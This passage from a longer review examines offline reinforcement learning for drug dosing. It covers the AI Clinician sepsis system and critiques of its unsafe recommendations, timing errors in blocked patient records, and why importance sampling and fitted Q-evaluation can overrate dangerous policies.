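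The team's random baseline policy gives reason to doubt the models. It kept glucose in range 61.75% of the time, with only 5.88% below 70 mg/dL, even though it recommended injections of up to 15 units regardless of need. Glucose also varied less under random advice than in the participants' real lives, with a standard deviation of 21% of the mean compared with 29%. The models are probably too smooth and may underestimate the effect of a badly timed dose. A model learned from records has the same gaps in its data as a policy learned from them.

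The study's evidence that conservative methods help is also mixed. On the same fixed data, an algorithm without a conservative penalty kept glucose in range 71.36% of the time, 14 percentage points less than the best method. But that algorithm did no better, at 69.36%, when it could try actions in the simulator and correct its mistakes, so overvalued untried actions are unlikely to explain most of the gap. TD3-BC reached 83.76%, not significantly different from the best result.

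Frost and colleagues found that conservative and implicit Q-learning could both beat the controller that generated their data, again in the UVA/Padova simulator. The methods did so consistently only when the records kept the original timing of each decision. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a test platform for sepsis and low blood pressure, with patients simulated by models learned from data. It includes a "guarded" form of conservative Q-learning, which also penalises overestimates in states with little data.

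Frost and Harris trained on real intensive-care decisions, and their conservative and implicit policies scored higher than the clinicians. But those scores are estimates from the same hospital's records, and no patient received the recommended doses. The estimates can have extrapolation errors of their own, and they can be confounded by factors missing from the records, such as the patient's appearance at the bedside.

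### The cost of staying close to past practice

Imitating clinicians avoids most untried doses, but it also copies their mistakes. In the earlier example, 90% of patients received a dose worth −30 and 10% received one worth 0, so imitation yields an average of −27. A good offline method can find the dose worth 0 because some clinicians already gave it. If there were also two doses that nobody gave, one worth +20 and the other −200, the records would offer no way to tell them apart. An offline method that chooses only doses found in the records gives up a possible gain of 20 points to avoid a possible loss of 200.

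How much a method can improve on the practice in the records therefore depends on how much that practice varied. Fujimoto and colleagues trained their method on data from a robot controller that acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. The learned policy did much better than the controller, because the data contained good actions as well as bad ones. When the data came from an expert, plain imitation did best. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that when all the data came from a single behaviour policy, existing offline methods failed to outperform that policy. A hospital where everyone follows the same protocol may produce records of this kind.

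Poor data can also make a cautious method perform worse. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning did worse in two simulated walking tasks as the share of random actions in the data rose.

Emerson and colleagues tested the effect of poor practice by training TD3-BC on data from badly tuned controllers. With the settings ranked twentieth, the learned policy improved on the controller, raising time in range by 3.9 percentage points and reducing time below 70 mg/dL by 4.7 points. But time in range was still 13.2 points lower, and time below 70 was 8.1 points higher, than under a policy trained on the best settings. That is almost two extra hours of low glucose a day, and the increase alone is twice the recommended limit of 4% for total time below range.

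How close a policy appears to past practice also depends on the measure. *GUIDE* compared its policy's actions with each person's history and found an average cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the features have the same proportions. Cosine similarity ignores size, so a policy that doubled every feature, including the insulin doses, would still score 1. On a second measure, the features differed from the person's history by an average of 84%.

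Researchers must also choose how closely the algorithm should keep to past practice, by setting α in the penalties or n and Φ in batch-constrained Q-learning. They usually try several settings and keep the one that performs best, but with real patients this would require the experiments that offline learning is meant to avoid. Emerson and colleagues therefore kept the algorithms' original settings, most of which came from work on simulated robots.

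## Unsafe sepsis doses recommended by the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, a 2018 research system, is a prominent example of a dosing policy learned offline from hospital records. It recommended doses of fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Its developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, estimated in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) that its recommendations were better than the doctors' choices in the records. Critics replied within months that some of the system's recommendations could seriously harm patients.

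### How the system chose a dose

Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on 17,083 admissions of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units across the United States. For each patient, they used 48 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, recorded over up to 72 hours and summarised in four-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state.

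The action was a level of vasopressor paired with a level of fluid, which gave 25 combinations:

| Level | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg of body weight per minute) | Fluid over four hours (mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 0.08 | Up to 50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | Above 0.45 | Above 530 |

The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards and a discount factor of 0.99.

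The method, policy iteration, uses counts of how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination of doses. Suppose that, after one combination, 60% of patients moved to a state worth 80 and 40% to a state worth 20. That combination is worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20) = 55.4. If another combination led to the two states equally often, it would be worth 49.5, so a policy that used it would switch to the first. The switch changes the values of other states, so the program recalculates them all and repeats the process until no switch raises any state's value.

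To avoid overvaluing untried doses, Komorowski and colleagues restricted the model to dose combinations that clinicians had used fairly often and dropped any transition that occurred fewer than five times. They built 500 versions of the model and kept the one with the highest value by a cautious estimate.

In the test hospitals, the chosen policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while patients received them 17% of the time. It also recommended less fluid on average than patients received. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doses were close to the policy's recommendations.

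The estimated benefit is implausibly large. The Boston records averaged about 14 steps per patient. Discounted over that many steps, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 2%, but 16.4% of the test patients died in hospital. Better doses of two treatments are unlikely to prevent nearly nine in ten of those deaths.

The system is now mainly of historical interest. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician* page presents it as released research code, and *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used its suggestions for 24 patient scenarios in an experiment on prescribing. Ren and Liao (2026) write in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* that clinical use of medical reinforcement learning "remains far from reality".

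### Untreated low blood pressure

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published description. They trained their version on 5,366 Boston patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided time into one-hour blocks. One patient's blood pressure was often below 65 mmHg, the usual minimum target, during a 15-hour stretch in which the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment.

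Jeter and colleagues partly blamed the reward, which depended only on survival and so gave the program no direct signal that fluids and vasopressors raise blood pressure. They also objected to importance sampling, the method used to estimate a policy's value, because it gives little weight to patients whose doctors acted differently from the policy. If a policy withholds treatment from the sickest patients, their deaths could therefore have little effect on its estimated value.

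They also found a warning sign in the original paper. In most of their 500 models, Komorowski and colleagues had estimated a higher value for never giving either drug than for the clinicians' care.

Jeter and colleagues also worried about the opposite mistake, giving vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure. Suppose a patient's pressure is 50 mmHg for one hour, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 75 for the next three hours. The average for the four-hour block is about 69, which is above the target. The record then shows acceptable pressure and a high dose of vasopressor, and if the patient survives, the program learns that the combination works.

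The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). Their strongest point is that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a different set of patients, and that one patient proves very little. This patient's own doctors had also tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, so they may have had a reason that is not in the record.

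Their defence of the no-drug estimate is weaker. They explained that it relies only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. This explains the number well, but it also means that the method can rank an obviously dangerous policy above real care. They argued that the AI Clinician could not share the problem because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out a policy of treating nobody, but the AI Clinician could still undertreat some of the sickest patients while giving low doses to many others.

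They pointed to trials in which treatments improved short-term measurements but led to worse survival, so adding a reward for blood pressure could itself do harm. They accepted that four-hour blocks were coarse and called them a compromise with the available data.

Komorowski and colleagues also offered evidence that the system avoids strange doses. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the clinicians' decisions matched the recommended combination. In the other 237, nearly a third, 5% or less did. An average state contained about 260 blocks of training data, so 5% is only 13 blocks. If 20% of patients died whatever the dose, a combination used 13 times would be followed by no deaths about 5% of the time by chance, giving it the kind of high score the program selects for.

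The reply also exposed a flaw in the evidence linking matching doses to survival. The original analysis averaged each patient's dose differences over the whole stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

The AI Clinician's developers wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and that it might have learned some wrong decisions.

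### Abrupt vasopressor changes

Vasopressor doses can also be unsafe if they change too quickly. Noradrenaline has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so a change in dose takes effect almost at once. A sudden increase can cause very high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sudden decrease can make blood pressure drop dangerously low. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually.

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for sudden changes in vasopressor dose in a related system. It used a neural network in place of the AI Clinician's 750 states, but had the same 25 dose combinations and learned from the same database. The typical doses at its five vasopressor levels were 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kg per minute. Jia and colleagues counted the patients for whom the policy went from zero to the top level,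 or back, in a single step.

| Policy | Patients with a maximum jump (of 2,160) | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Learned policy | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Learned policy after changes | 170 (7.9%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The jumps are a natural result of choosing each dose separately. Suppose the estimates in one condition are 5.02 for no drug and 5.01 for the top dose, and in a slightly different condition they are reversed. The two doses are rated almost equally in both conditions, but a patient who moves back and forth between the conditions will go from no drug to the top dose and back.

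Jia and colleagues added the latest change in vasopressor dose to the patient's state and penalized any jump above 0.75 during training. Maximum jumps fell by 77.5% but were still three times as common as under the clinicians. An increase from 0.04 to 0.786 is neither penalized nor counted because the change is only 0.746, even though it is practically as abrupt as a jump above the limit.

The changes also removed about three quarters of the policy's estimated advantage over the clinicians. If the estimates are right, making the policy safer also made it less effective. But part of the advantage may never have existed, because the estimates came from a model fitted to past records.

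The 35% figure does not predict what would happen on a ward, because the program made each recommendation for the condition the patient had reached under the doctors' treatment. If the patient had received the top dose, their blood pressure four hours later would have been different, and so would the next recommendation. A nurse could also spread a large change over the four hours. Jia and colleagues did not test the AI Clinician itself, so their result shows a weakness in this type of design but not how often the AI Clinician had it.

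The AI Clinician's developers responded by working with the critics. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* describes how the developers applied a safety engineering method to their system with Jia's help.

### Four hazardous scenarios

That collaboration produced the most direct test of the AI Clinician's safety. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined, with expert clinicians' help, four situations in which a dose would be clearly too low or too high. They then counted how often the clinicians in the Boston records chose such a dose. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

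| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor (above 0.65) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
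| D | Blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and central venous pressure of 15 or more | Maximum fluid (above 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The AI Clinician recommended significantly fewer hazardous doses than the clinicians had given in scenarios A, B and D. The difference in scenario C was not significant. Because doctors disagree about what counts as low or high pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of limits and found the same pattern.

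Out of 984,269 decisions overall, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous ones and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079, a small difference of about 7%.

These totals are also relevant to Jeter and colleagues' complaint. The original AI Clinician did better than clinicians in scenarios B and D, so those two account for at most 6,503 of its 20,079 hazardous recommendations, and scenario C accounts for at most 661. The remaining 12,900 or more were in scenario A, so the system recommended almost no treatment in at least 44% of the cases where blood pressure was below 55 mmHg. Jeter and colleagues' single patient was poor evidence, but the system did often recommend leaving low blood pressure untreated, as doctors also often did.

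Festor and colleagues next changed the reward, subtracting 30 points each time a clinician in the training records had made one of the hazardous decisions. They chose this penalty by trial and error, then retrained the system with Q-learning. The new policy made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians. It recommended more low-dose vasopressors, perhaps to correct low blood pressure that the old policy had left untreated.

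Compared with the original AI Clinician, however, retraining removed only 1,150 hazardous recommendations, or about 6%. One reason may be that the penalty is too small. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so, ignoring discounting, the 30-point penalty offsets a gain of 15 percentage points in survival. The program will still recommend a hazardous dose if it estimates that the dose improves survival by more. Grouping patients into states could also weaken the penalty. If only one in ten patients in a state has a pressure below 55, leaving patients in that state untreated incurs an average penalty of only 3 points.

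The clinicians' total is also slightly uncertain, because the four counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than Festor and colleagues report. Some decisions may belong to two scenarios, or the sum may contain an error. With the higher figure, the retrained policy's reduction would be 16%.

Festor and colleagues concluded that the safer policy performed almost as well as the original, because its estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. These estimates are weak evidence. If the scale still ran from −100 to +100, the original policy's value would mean that almost no patients died, and the clinicians' value that about half did. But in the original Boston data, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days.

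A lower count of hazardous decisions also doesn't prove that patients would do better. In scenario A, the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so their doctors may have reasonably accepted low blood pressure because they were otherwise fairly well. Doctors may also keep blood pressure high deliberately, for example after some brain haemorrhages. Festor and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and did not compare the outcomes of safe and hazardous decisions.

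### Why a helpful drug can look harmful

The sickest patients get the most treatment, so a drug can appear to cause the deaths it was meant to prevent. This is called confounding by indication (an indication is the reason for giving a treatment). In the invented example below, a high dose of vasopressor saves lives in both groups of patients.

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Less sick patients | 90 of 900 die (10%) | 5 of 100 die (5%) |
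| Sicker patients | 60 of 100 die (60%) | 450 of 900 die (50%) |
| All patients | 150 of 1,000 die (15%) | 455 of 1,000 die (45.5%) |

If the record shows how sick each patient is, the program can compare the doses within each group, and it correctly chooses the high dose. If the record doesn't show this, the program can compare only the overall averages in the bottom row. Under the AI Clinician's reward, the low dose averages 70 and the high dose averages 9, so the program learns to withhold a drug that helps everyone.

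Methods that keep a policy close to past practice don't prevent this mistake. In the example, 1,000 patients received each dose, so neither dose departs from past practice. Collecting more records would only make the misleading averages more precise.

The AI Clinician's 48 measurements included many signs of severe illness, which gave it some protection against confounding by severity. But it grouped all patients into 750 states, and the patients who received more treatment within a state could still be the sicker ones.

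This bias pushes a policy towards less treatment. It could partly explain why the AI Clinician recommended less fluid, although Komorowski and colleagues cite a small trial whose results also pointed towards restricting fluid. The bias cannot explain why the system recommended more vasopressor than the doctors had given.

### Comfort care and the lactate test

The records are especially misleading when doctors and families decide that treatment can no longer help a patient. They may stop the vasopressor and focus on the patient's comfort, but in the data this looks like a doctor responding to very severe shock by giving less of the drug.

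A program that imitates the average decision can turn this pattern into a rule. Suppose that doctors give every patient with moderately high lactate a dose of 0.4. Among patients with very high lactate, they give 0.5 to the 70% still in active treatment and nothing to the 30% in comfort care. The average dose for very high lactate is then only 0.35, even though the patients in active treatment receive more than 0.4.

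Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude these patients by removing anyone who had received a vasopressor, was no longer on it when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. This rule misses patients who died later and those who never received a vasopressor because doctors had already decided to limit treatment. Festor and colleagues accept that some patients at the end of life remained in the data.

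Ren and Liao call the resulting failure "toxic mimicry" and designed a test for it. They trained two programs on the Boston sepsis records. One, a Medical Decision Transformer, learned to predict the clinicians' doses from a patient's measurements and earlier doses. The other used conservative Q-learning, without earlier doses as input, and gave less weight to the most common decisions. Ren and Liao then replaced the lactate values in each test patient's record with a series of 15 levels, from very low to extremely high, and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for stronger treatment as lactate rises.

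The first program's average treatment instead fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and only partly recovered at the extreme levels. The second program's treatment rose steadily, by about 10% in total. The first program had scored better on the usual measures, predicting the clinicians' doses more accurately and having a slightly higher estimated value (65.3 compared with 63.4).

Ren and Liao describe the fall as a reduction in vasopressor, but this test measured the combined size of the fluid and vasopressor doses, so it can't show which fell. Their clearest evidence about vasopressors comes from another test, in which they lowered blood pressure, either alone or while raising heart rate and lactate. The second program increased the vasopressor more steeply when all three signs worsened. On newer records from the same hospital, the first program recommended less vasopressor for these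 sicker patients than for patients with low blood pressure alone.

Comfort care is a plausible cause, but Ren and Liao did not identify the patients in comfort care or check whether the pattern disappeared without them. The two programs also differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference helped. And the test creates some patients with extreme lactate but otherwise unchanged readings, a combination that would have been rare in both programs' training data. Whatever the cause, the unsafe response is real, and a hospital would want to find it before using the program.

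### Later events informing earlier decisions

Dividing the data into four-hour blocks also causes a timing error. A program needs to learn which dose to give based on the patient's condition beforehand. But a block's summary is complete only at the end of the block, after the doctor has given that block's doses. If researchers pair the summary with the doses from the same block, the program learns from measurements taken after the dosing decision, which the treatment may have changed.

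Consider an invented patient:

| Block | Average blood pressure (mmHg) | Vasopressor given |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | 55 | None |
| 12:00–16:00 | 70 | High dose |
| 16:00–20:00 | 75 | Low dose |

The doctor saw the low pressure in the morning, gave a high dose at noon, and reduced it once the pressure had recovered. But pairing each pressure with the dose in the same row makes it look as if the doctor gave no drug at 55 and a high dose at 70. A program that learns from these pairs could leave low pressure untreated and give vasopressors to patients who don't need them, the two mistakes that worried Jeter and colleagues. Pairing each summary with the dose in the following block fixes this, because 55 then goes with the high dose and 70 with the low one.

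In May 2026, Tang and colleagues reported in *Off by a beat* that this error is widespread. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis contained the error, including their own earlier work. Policies trained on the misaligned data would overtreat or undertreat patients in nearly half of all states.

Tang and colleagues also estimated the effect on survival, using simulations based on clinical data. Policies with the timing error left average mortality unchanged, while policies with the timing corrected reduced it by 8–10%. The error could still have harmed some patients, because lives saved in some states can offset deaths from wrong doses in others. The 8–10% estimate depends on the simulations being accurate, and no patient has been shown to benefit from the correction.

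Komorowski and colleagues defined the patient's state and the treatment over the same four-hour periods, so the AI Clinician probably has this error too.

Moving the doses by one block solves only part of the problem. A doctor who gives a vasopressor at 14:00 may be reacting to a fall in pressure at 13:50, which is not in the summary for 08:00–12:00. Shorter blocks reduce such gaps. Sun and Tang compared several block lengths in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2026) and got the best and most stable results overall with one-hour and two-hour blocks.

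The timing error is hard to notice because researchers usually prepare the training and test records in the same way, so a policy trained on misaligned pairs scores well on other misaligned pairs. Frost and colleagues saw a similar effect in their diabetes simulator. Policies trained on records divided into fixed time blocks performed badly when decisions were made at irregular times, but tests on records divided in the same way did not reveal this.

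## Why tests on past data can miss a dangerous policy

Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how well a new policy would do if clinicians used it. The high values reported for the AI Clinician came from this kind of test. Most dosing policies have no other evidence supporting them. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three tested their policies in a trial on people, two tested them in a simulator, and the other 45 relied on past records alone.

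The two main methods for testing a policy on past data can both give a dangerous policy a good score. Importance sampling uses the outcomes of patients whose clinicians happened to do what the new policy recommends. Fitted Q-evaluation trains a network to predict how patients would fare under the policy.

### Importance sampling

Suppose clinicians gave a high dose to 20 of 100 patients in the same condition, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Importance sampling counts each of those 20 patients five times, so that they stand in for the whole hundred, and ignores the other 80. Over a series of decisions, the weight of a patient's record is

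w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

where π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy gives dose a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that clinicians give it. The policy's estimated value is the average of w · G over all patients, where G is the patient's return.

The estimate is right on average if three assumptions hold. The records must include everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome, or the 20 patients may differ from the other 80 in ways the weights don't correct. Clinicians must have sometimes given each dose that the policy would give. The probabilities b must also be accurate, but nobody recorded them, so researchers have to estimate them.

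Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can confirm the first assumption. Even if a hospital recorded everything, the program's summary of the patient may lose some of it. They sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and then repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

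### How few records count

Most learned policies specify exactly one dose in each state. A patient's record then counts in the test only if the clinicians gave that dose at every step. If clinicians match the policy half the time, the chance that they match it for 20 decisions in a row is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If they match it 80% of the time, the chance is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

The few records that match the policy's doses get enormous weights. If clinicians choose the policy's dose with probability 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a matching record has a weight of 2²⁰, about a million. If only one of 3,855 patients matches, and that patient survives with a return of +100, the policy's estimated value would be about 27,000, even though the maximum return is 100. If no patient matches, the estimate is zero. Gottesman and colleagues saw errors of this kind in real sepsis data, where the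 basic estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

The usual remedy is to divide by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

value = Σ wG / Σ w

This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces a bias. If only one record matches, the estimate is simply that patient's outcome.

Effective sample size measures how many patients an estimate really rests on:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

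The effective sample size for 100 patients is 100 if they all have equal weights, but about 4 if one patient has a weight of 99 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1.

Gottesman and colleagues, including AI Clinician developers Komorowski and Celi, tested a similar sepsis policy with 750 states and 25 dose combinations. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. The effective sample size therefore averaged at most 25, and unequal weights would make it smaller. If five of 25 equally weighted patients died, the true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 41%.

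Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for all patients. Clinicians have fewer chances to depart from the policy during a short stay. The test therefore provides very little evidence about the long, difficult cases in which a bad dosing rule has the most time to do harm. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

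The same data made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors look better than every other policy tested, including the doctors' own. As with the similar result for the AI Clinician's models, the only matching records came from untreated patients, who were at lower risk to begin with. The weights can correct for this only if the records include very sick patients who went untreated, since those patients have a small b and so a very large weight.

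Some studies plot the death rate against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends, which avoids the use of weights. For the AI Clinician, deaths were lowest where the gap was smallest. Gottesman and colleagues drew this plot for their own learned policy, for one that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. All three gave the same U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends little or nothing will tend to be close to the doses that survivors received. The random policy also recommended mostly small doses, because most of the dose levels were tiny compared with the highest one.

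### Choosing the policy with the best score

Researchers usually train many policies and keep the one that scores best, which tends to select policies whose scores are based on the least data. Sun and Tang saw this in 18,377 intensive-care stays with sepsis, using a scale on which 100 means that every patient survives. Policies with a small effective sample size scored close to 100, and scores fell as the effective sample size rose. Sun and Tang therefore rejected policies below a minimum effective sample size, but had to set it by hand because no standard exists.

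They also softened each policy before testing it, by letting it follow the clinicians' estimated habits 10% of the time. If a record disagrees with the policy at one step, it then keeps a tenth of its weight there instead of dropping to zero. This makes more records usable, but the tested policy differs slightly from the one that would recommend doses.

After these precautions, little evidence of an improvement remained. For the steadier of the two sets of policies, the 95% interval included the clinicians' survival rate of 94.1% in 15 of 16 tests. Yet the recommended doses differed substantially from those the clinicians gave.

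Shorter time blocks record the timing of a doctor's decisions more accurately, but they make evaluation harder because more decisions have to match the policy's. An 80-hour record contains 20 four-hour decisions or 80 one-hour decisions. If agreement stayed at 80% per decision, the share of matching records would fall from 1.2% to about one in 57 million. The real drop is smaller because doses often stay the same from one hour to the next. In Sun and Tang's validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour blocks but only about 80 with one-hour blocks.

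Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, turned these cautions into three questions for readers of such studies. Did the program have all the information that influenced the clinicians? How many patients is the estimate actually based on? Will the policy behave as intended in use? They concluded that past records are better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatments. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of software for managing heart pumps, also recommends reporting the effective sample size with every estimate.

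A score alone doesn't show how a policy behaves. In a 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues trained a program that could decide only when to put patients on a ventilator. It did so noticeably more often than clinicians, apparently because it identified patients who needed treatment but had no other treatment to offer them. It stopped overusing ventilators once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors. A clinician can spot a fault like this by reading the program's recommendations.

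### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need whole records to match. It trains a new network on single steps of treatment, moving each estimate towards

target = r + γ · Σ π(a′|s′) · Q(s′, a′)

where the sum covers the doses a′ that the policy might give next. Q-learning would use the highest estimate at this point. Fitted Q-evaluation uses the estimate for whatever the policy would do, so it measures the policy without trying to improve it. The policy's value is then the average estimate over patients' starting states.

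Fitted Q-evaluation can use a patient's data in its estimate even if the doctors agreed with the policy at only three of 20 steps. But it relies more heavily on its network, which must be able to represent the true values. The state must also contain what matters about the patient, and the records must cover the doses the policy gives. If the policy gives a dose that no patient in the same condition received, fitted Q-evaluation has to extrapolate. The policy may have chosen that dose because a similar network, trained on similar records, overvalued it.

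Fitted Q-evaluation is still much better than using the values a policy learned during its own training. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared the two on 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, using policies that chose among six drug strategies. The policies' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Importance sampling could not be used as a check because its effective sample size was only 0.21% of the records, even though each patient had just two decision points.

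Rhee showed that fitted Q-evaluation can go wrong even on a large and well-kept dataset. The method estimated a statistically significant improvement of 0.0101 over the doctors, and a standard check suggested that only very strong unrecorded factors could explain this away. But the reward depended on disability three months later, and information from before treatment explained 70% of the variation in that disability. When Rhee subtracted the disability and early deterioration that each patient's initial condition predicted, the improvement shrank to 0.0025, which is consistent with no improvement. The adjustment could also remove some real benefit, but removing 27%, Rhee's cautious estimate, would still have left about 0.0074. Most of the apparent gain therefore probably reflected how sick patients were on arrival.

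The two methods can also give opposite answers on whether a policy is better than the clinicians. One of Sun and Tang's policies scored 91.4 by importance sampling and 95.4 by fitted Q-evaluation, while the clinicians scored 94.1. The 95% intervals for fitted Q-evaluation were less than half a point wide, and several did not contain their own estimate, so they evidently leave out a large part of the error.

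Doubly robust methods start from a model's predictions and use importance weights to correct the errors seen in the records. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, the learned policy looked better than the doctors under one such method, but not under a method that used no model. The model was too optimistic, since its estimate of the policy's value was 70, when a death rate of zero would have been worth about 50.

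*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) treats agreement between a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation as more informative than either estimate alone, because extreme weights distort the first and extrapolation distorts the second. This is sensible, but both methods use the same records, so the estimates can agree and both be wrong if the records omit the reason for a dose or put events in the wrong order.

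Test results can depend as much on how researchers set up the test as on the policy. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The results varied significantly with the evaluation measure and with how the researchers defined the decision problem. In some cases, policies that chose at random beat the learned ones.

### A test against the truth

Frost and colleagues used the diabetes simulator to compare the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation with what insulin policies actually achieved.

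Frost and colleagues first examined the records of 12,238 real intensive-care patients on insulin drips. Clinicians typically raised the insulin 14 minutes after a high glucose reading and reduced it 8 minutes after a low one. Dividing such a record into time blocks can reverse the order of events, even when researchers avoid the sepsis timing error by pairing each dose with the readings from the previous block. Suppose glucose is normal all morning, rises at 13:00, and a nurse increases the insulin at 13:14. With blocks of 08:00–12:00 and 12:00–16:00, the processed record shows normal glucose, then more insulin, then high glucose. A program could learn that insulin raises glucose. Frost and colleagues found the order reversed in more than 70% of the cases where clinicians had reacted to an abnormal reading.

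In the simulated trial, a moderately good program treated virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, making decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. Frost and colleagues prepared four versions of its records: one with the original decision times, one as if the program had made a new decision every 10 minutes, one in two-hour blocks, and one in four-hour blocks. They trained 50 policies for each combination of algorithm and dataset, then ran them on six virtual patients not used in training.

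Conservative and implicit Q-learning beat the original program when they learned from the original decision times. When the records were grouped into four-hour blocks, every type of policy did worse than that program, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the unprocessed records. Policies that only imitated the grouped records were the most dangerous. Nearly all their episodes ended early, with glucose below 10 or above 600 mg/dL.

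Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the problem. For policies trained on blocked data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, on a scale where random dosing scores 0 and the original program scores 1. It was reasonably accurate for conservative and implicit Q-learning policies trained on the original times or on 10-minute steps. So the method can work, at least in this simulator, if the records preserve the order of events.

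Frost and colleagues propose three causes:

- **Blocks create events that never happened.** Besides reversing cause and effect, averaging can hide a spell of dangerously low glucose. A policy that exploits these false patterns gets a good score from a test on the same false patterns.
- **The policy expects to decide at the wrong times.** A policy trained on 10-minute steps may set a high insulin rate, expecting to lower it soon. At 3 units an hour, 10 minutes delivers half a unit. If the next decision comes two hours later, the patient has received 6 units.
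- **Small errors build up.** Treating a two-hour infusion as twelve separate decisions gives the policy twelve chances to make a mistake. If each had a 1% chance of pushing the patient into a condition missing from the records, the chance over two hours would be about 11%.

The experiment did not show how much each cause contributed. Its simulated decision times were random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient is getting worse. The virtual patients had few measurements, and a real record might contain other information that makes up for what averaging removes. The experiment never ran the policies trained on four-hour blocks at a four-hourly pace, so the change of pace may explain part of their poor performance. Frost and colleagues also did not test importance sampling, which works poorly when doses are continuous.

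### Different patients

Off-policy evaluation corrects for differences between the policy's doses and the clinicians' doses, but not for differences between the patients in the records and those the policy will treat. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy may not work well at another hospital, or even at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment have changed.

In an invented example, a policy raises survival among milder cases from 90% to 95% but lowers it among severe cases from 75% to 60%. At a hospital where 20% of cases are severe, overall survival rises from 87% to 88%, and the policy passes the test. At a hospital where half the cases are severe, the same policy lowers survival from 82.5% to 77.5%. Reporting the first hospital's results separately for mild and severe cases would have revealed the danger hidden in the average, if the data included enough severe cases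 whose treatment matched the policy.

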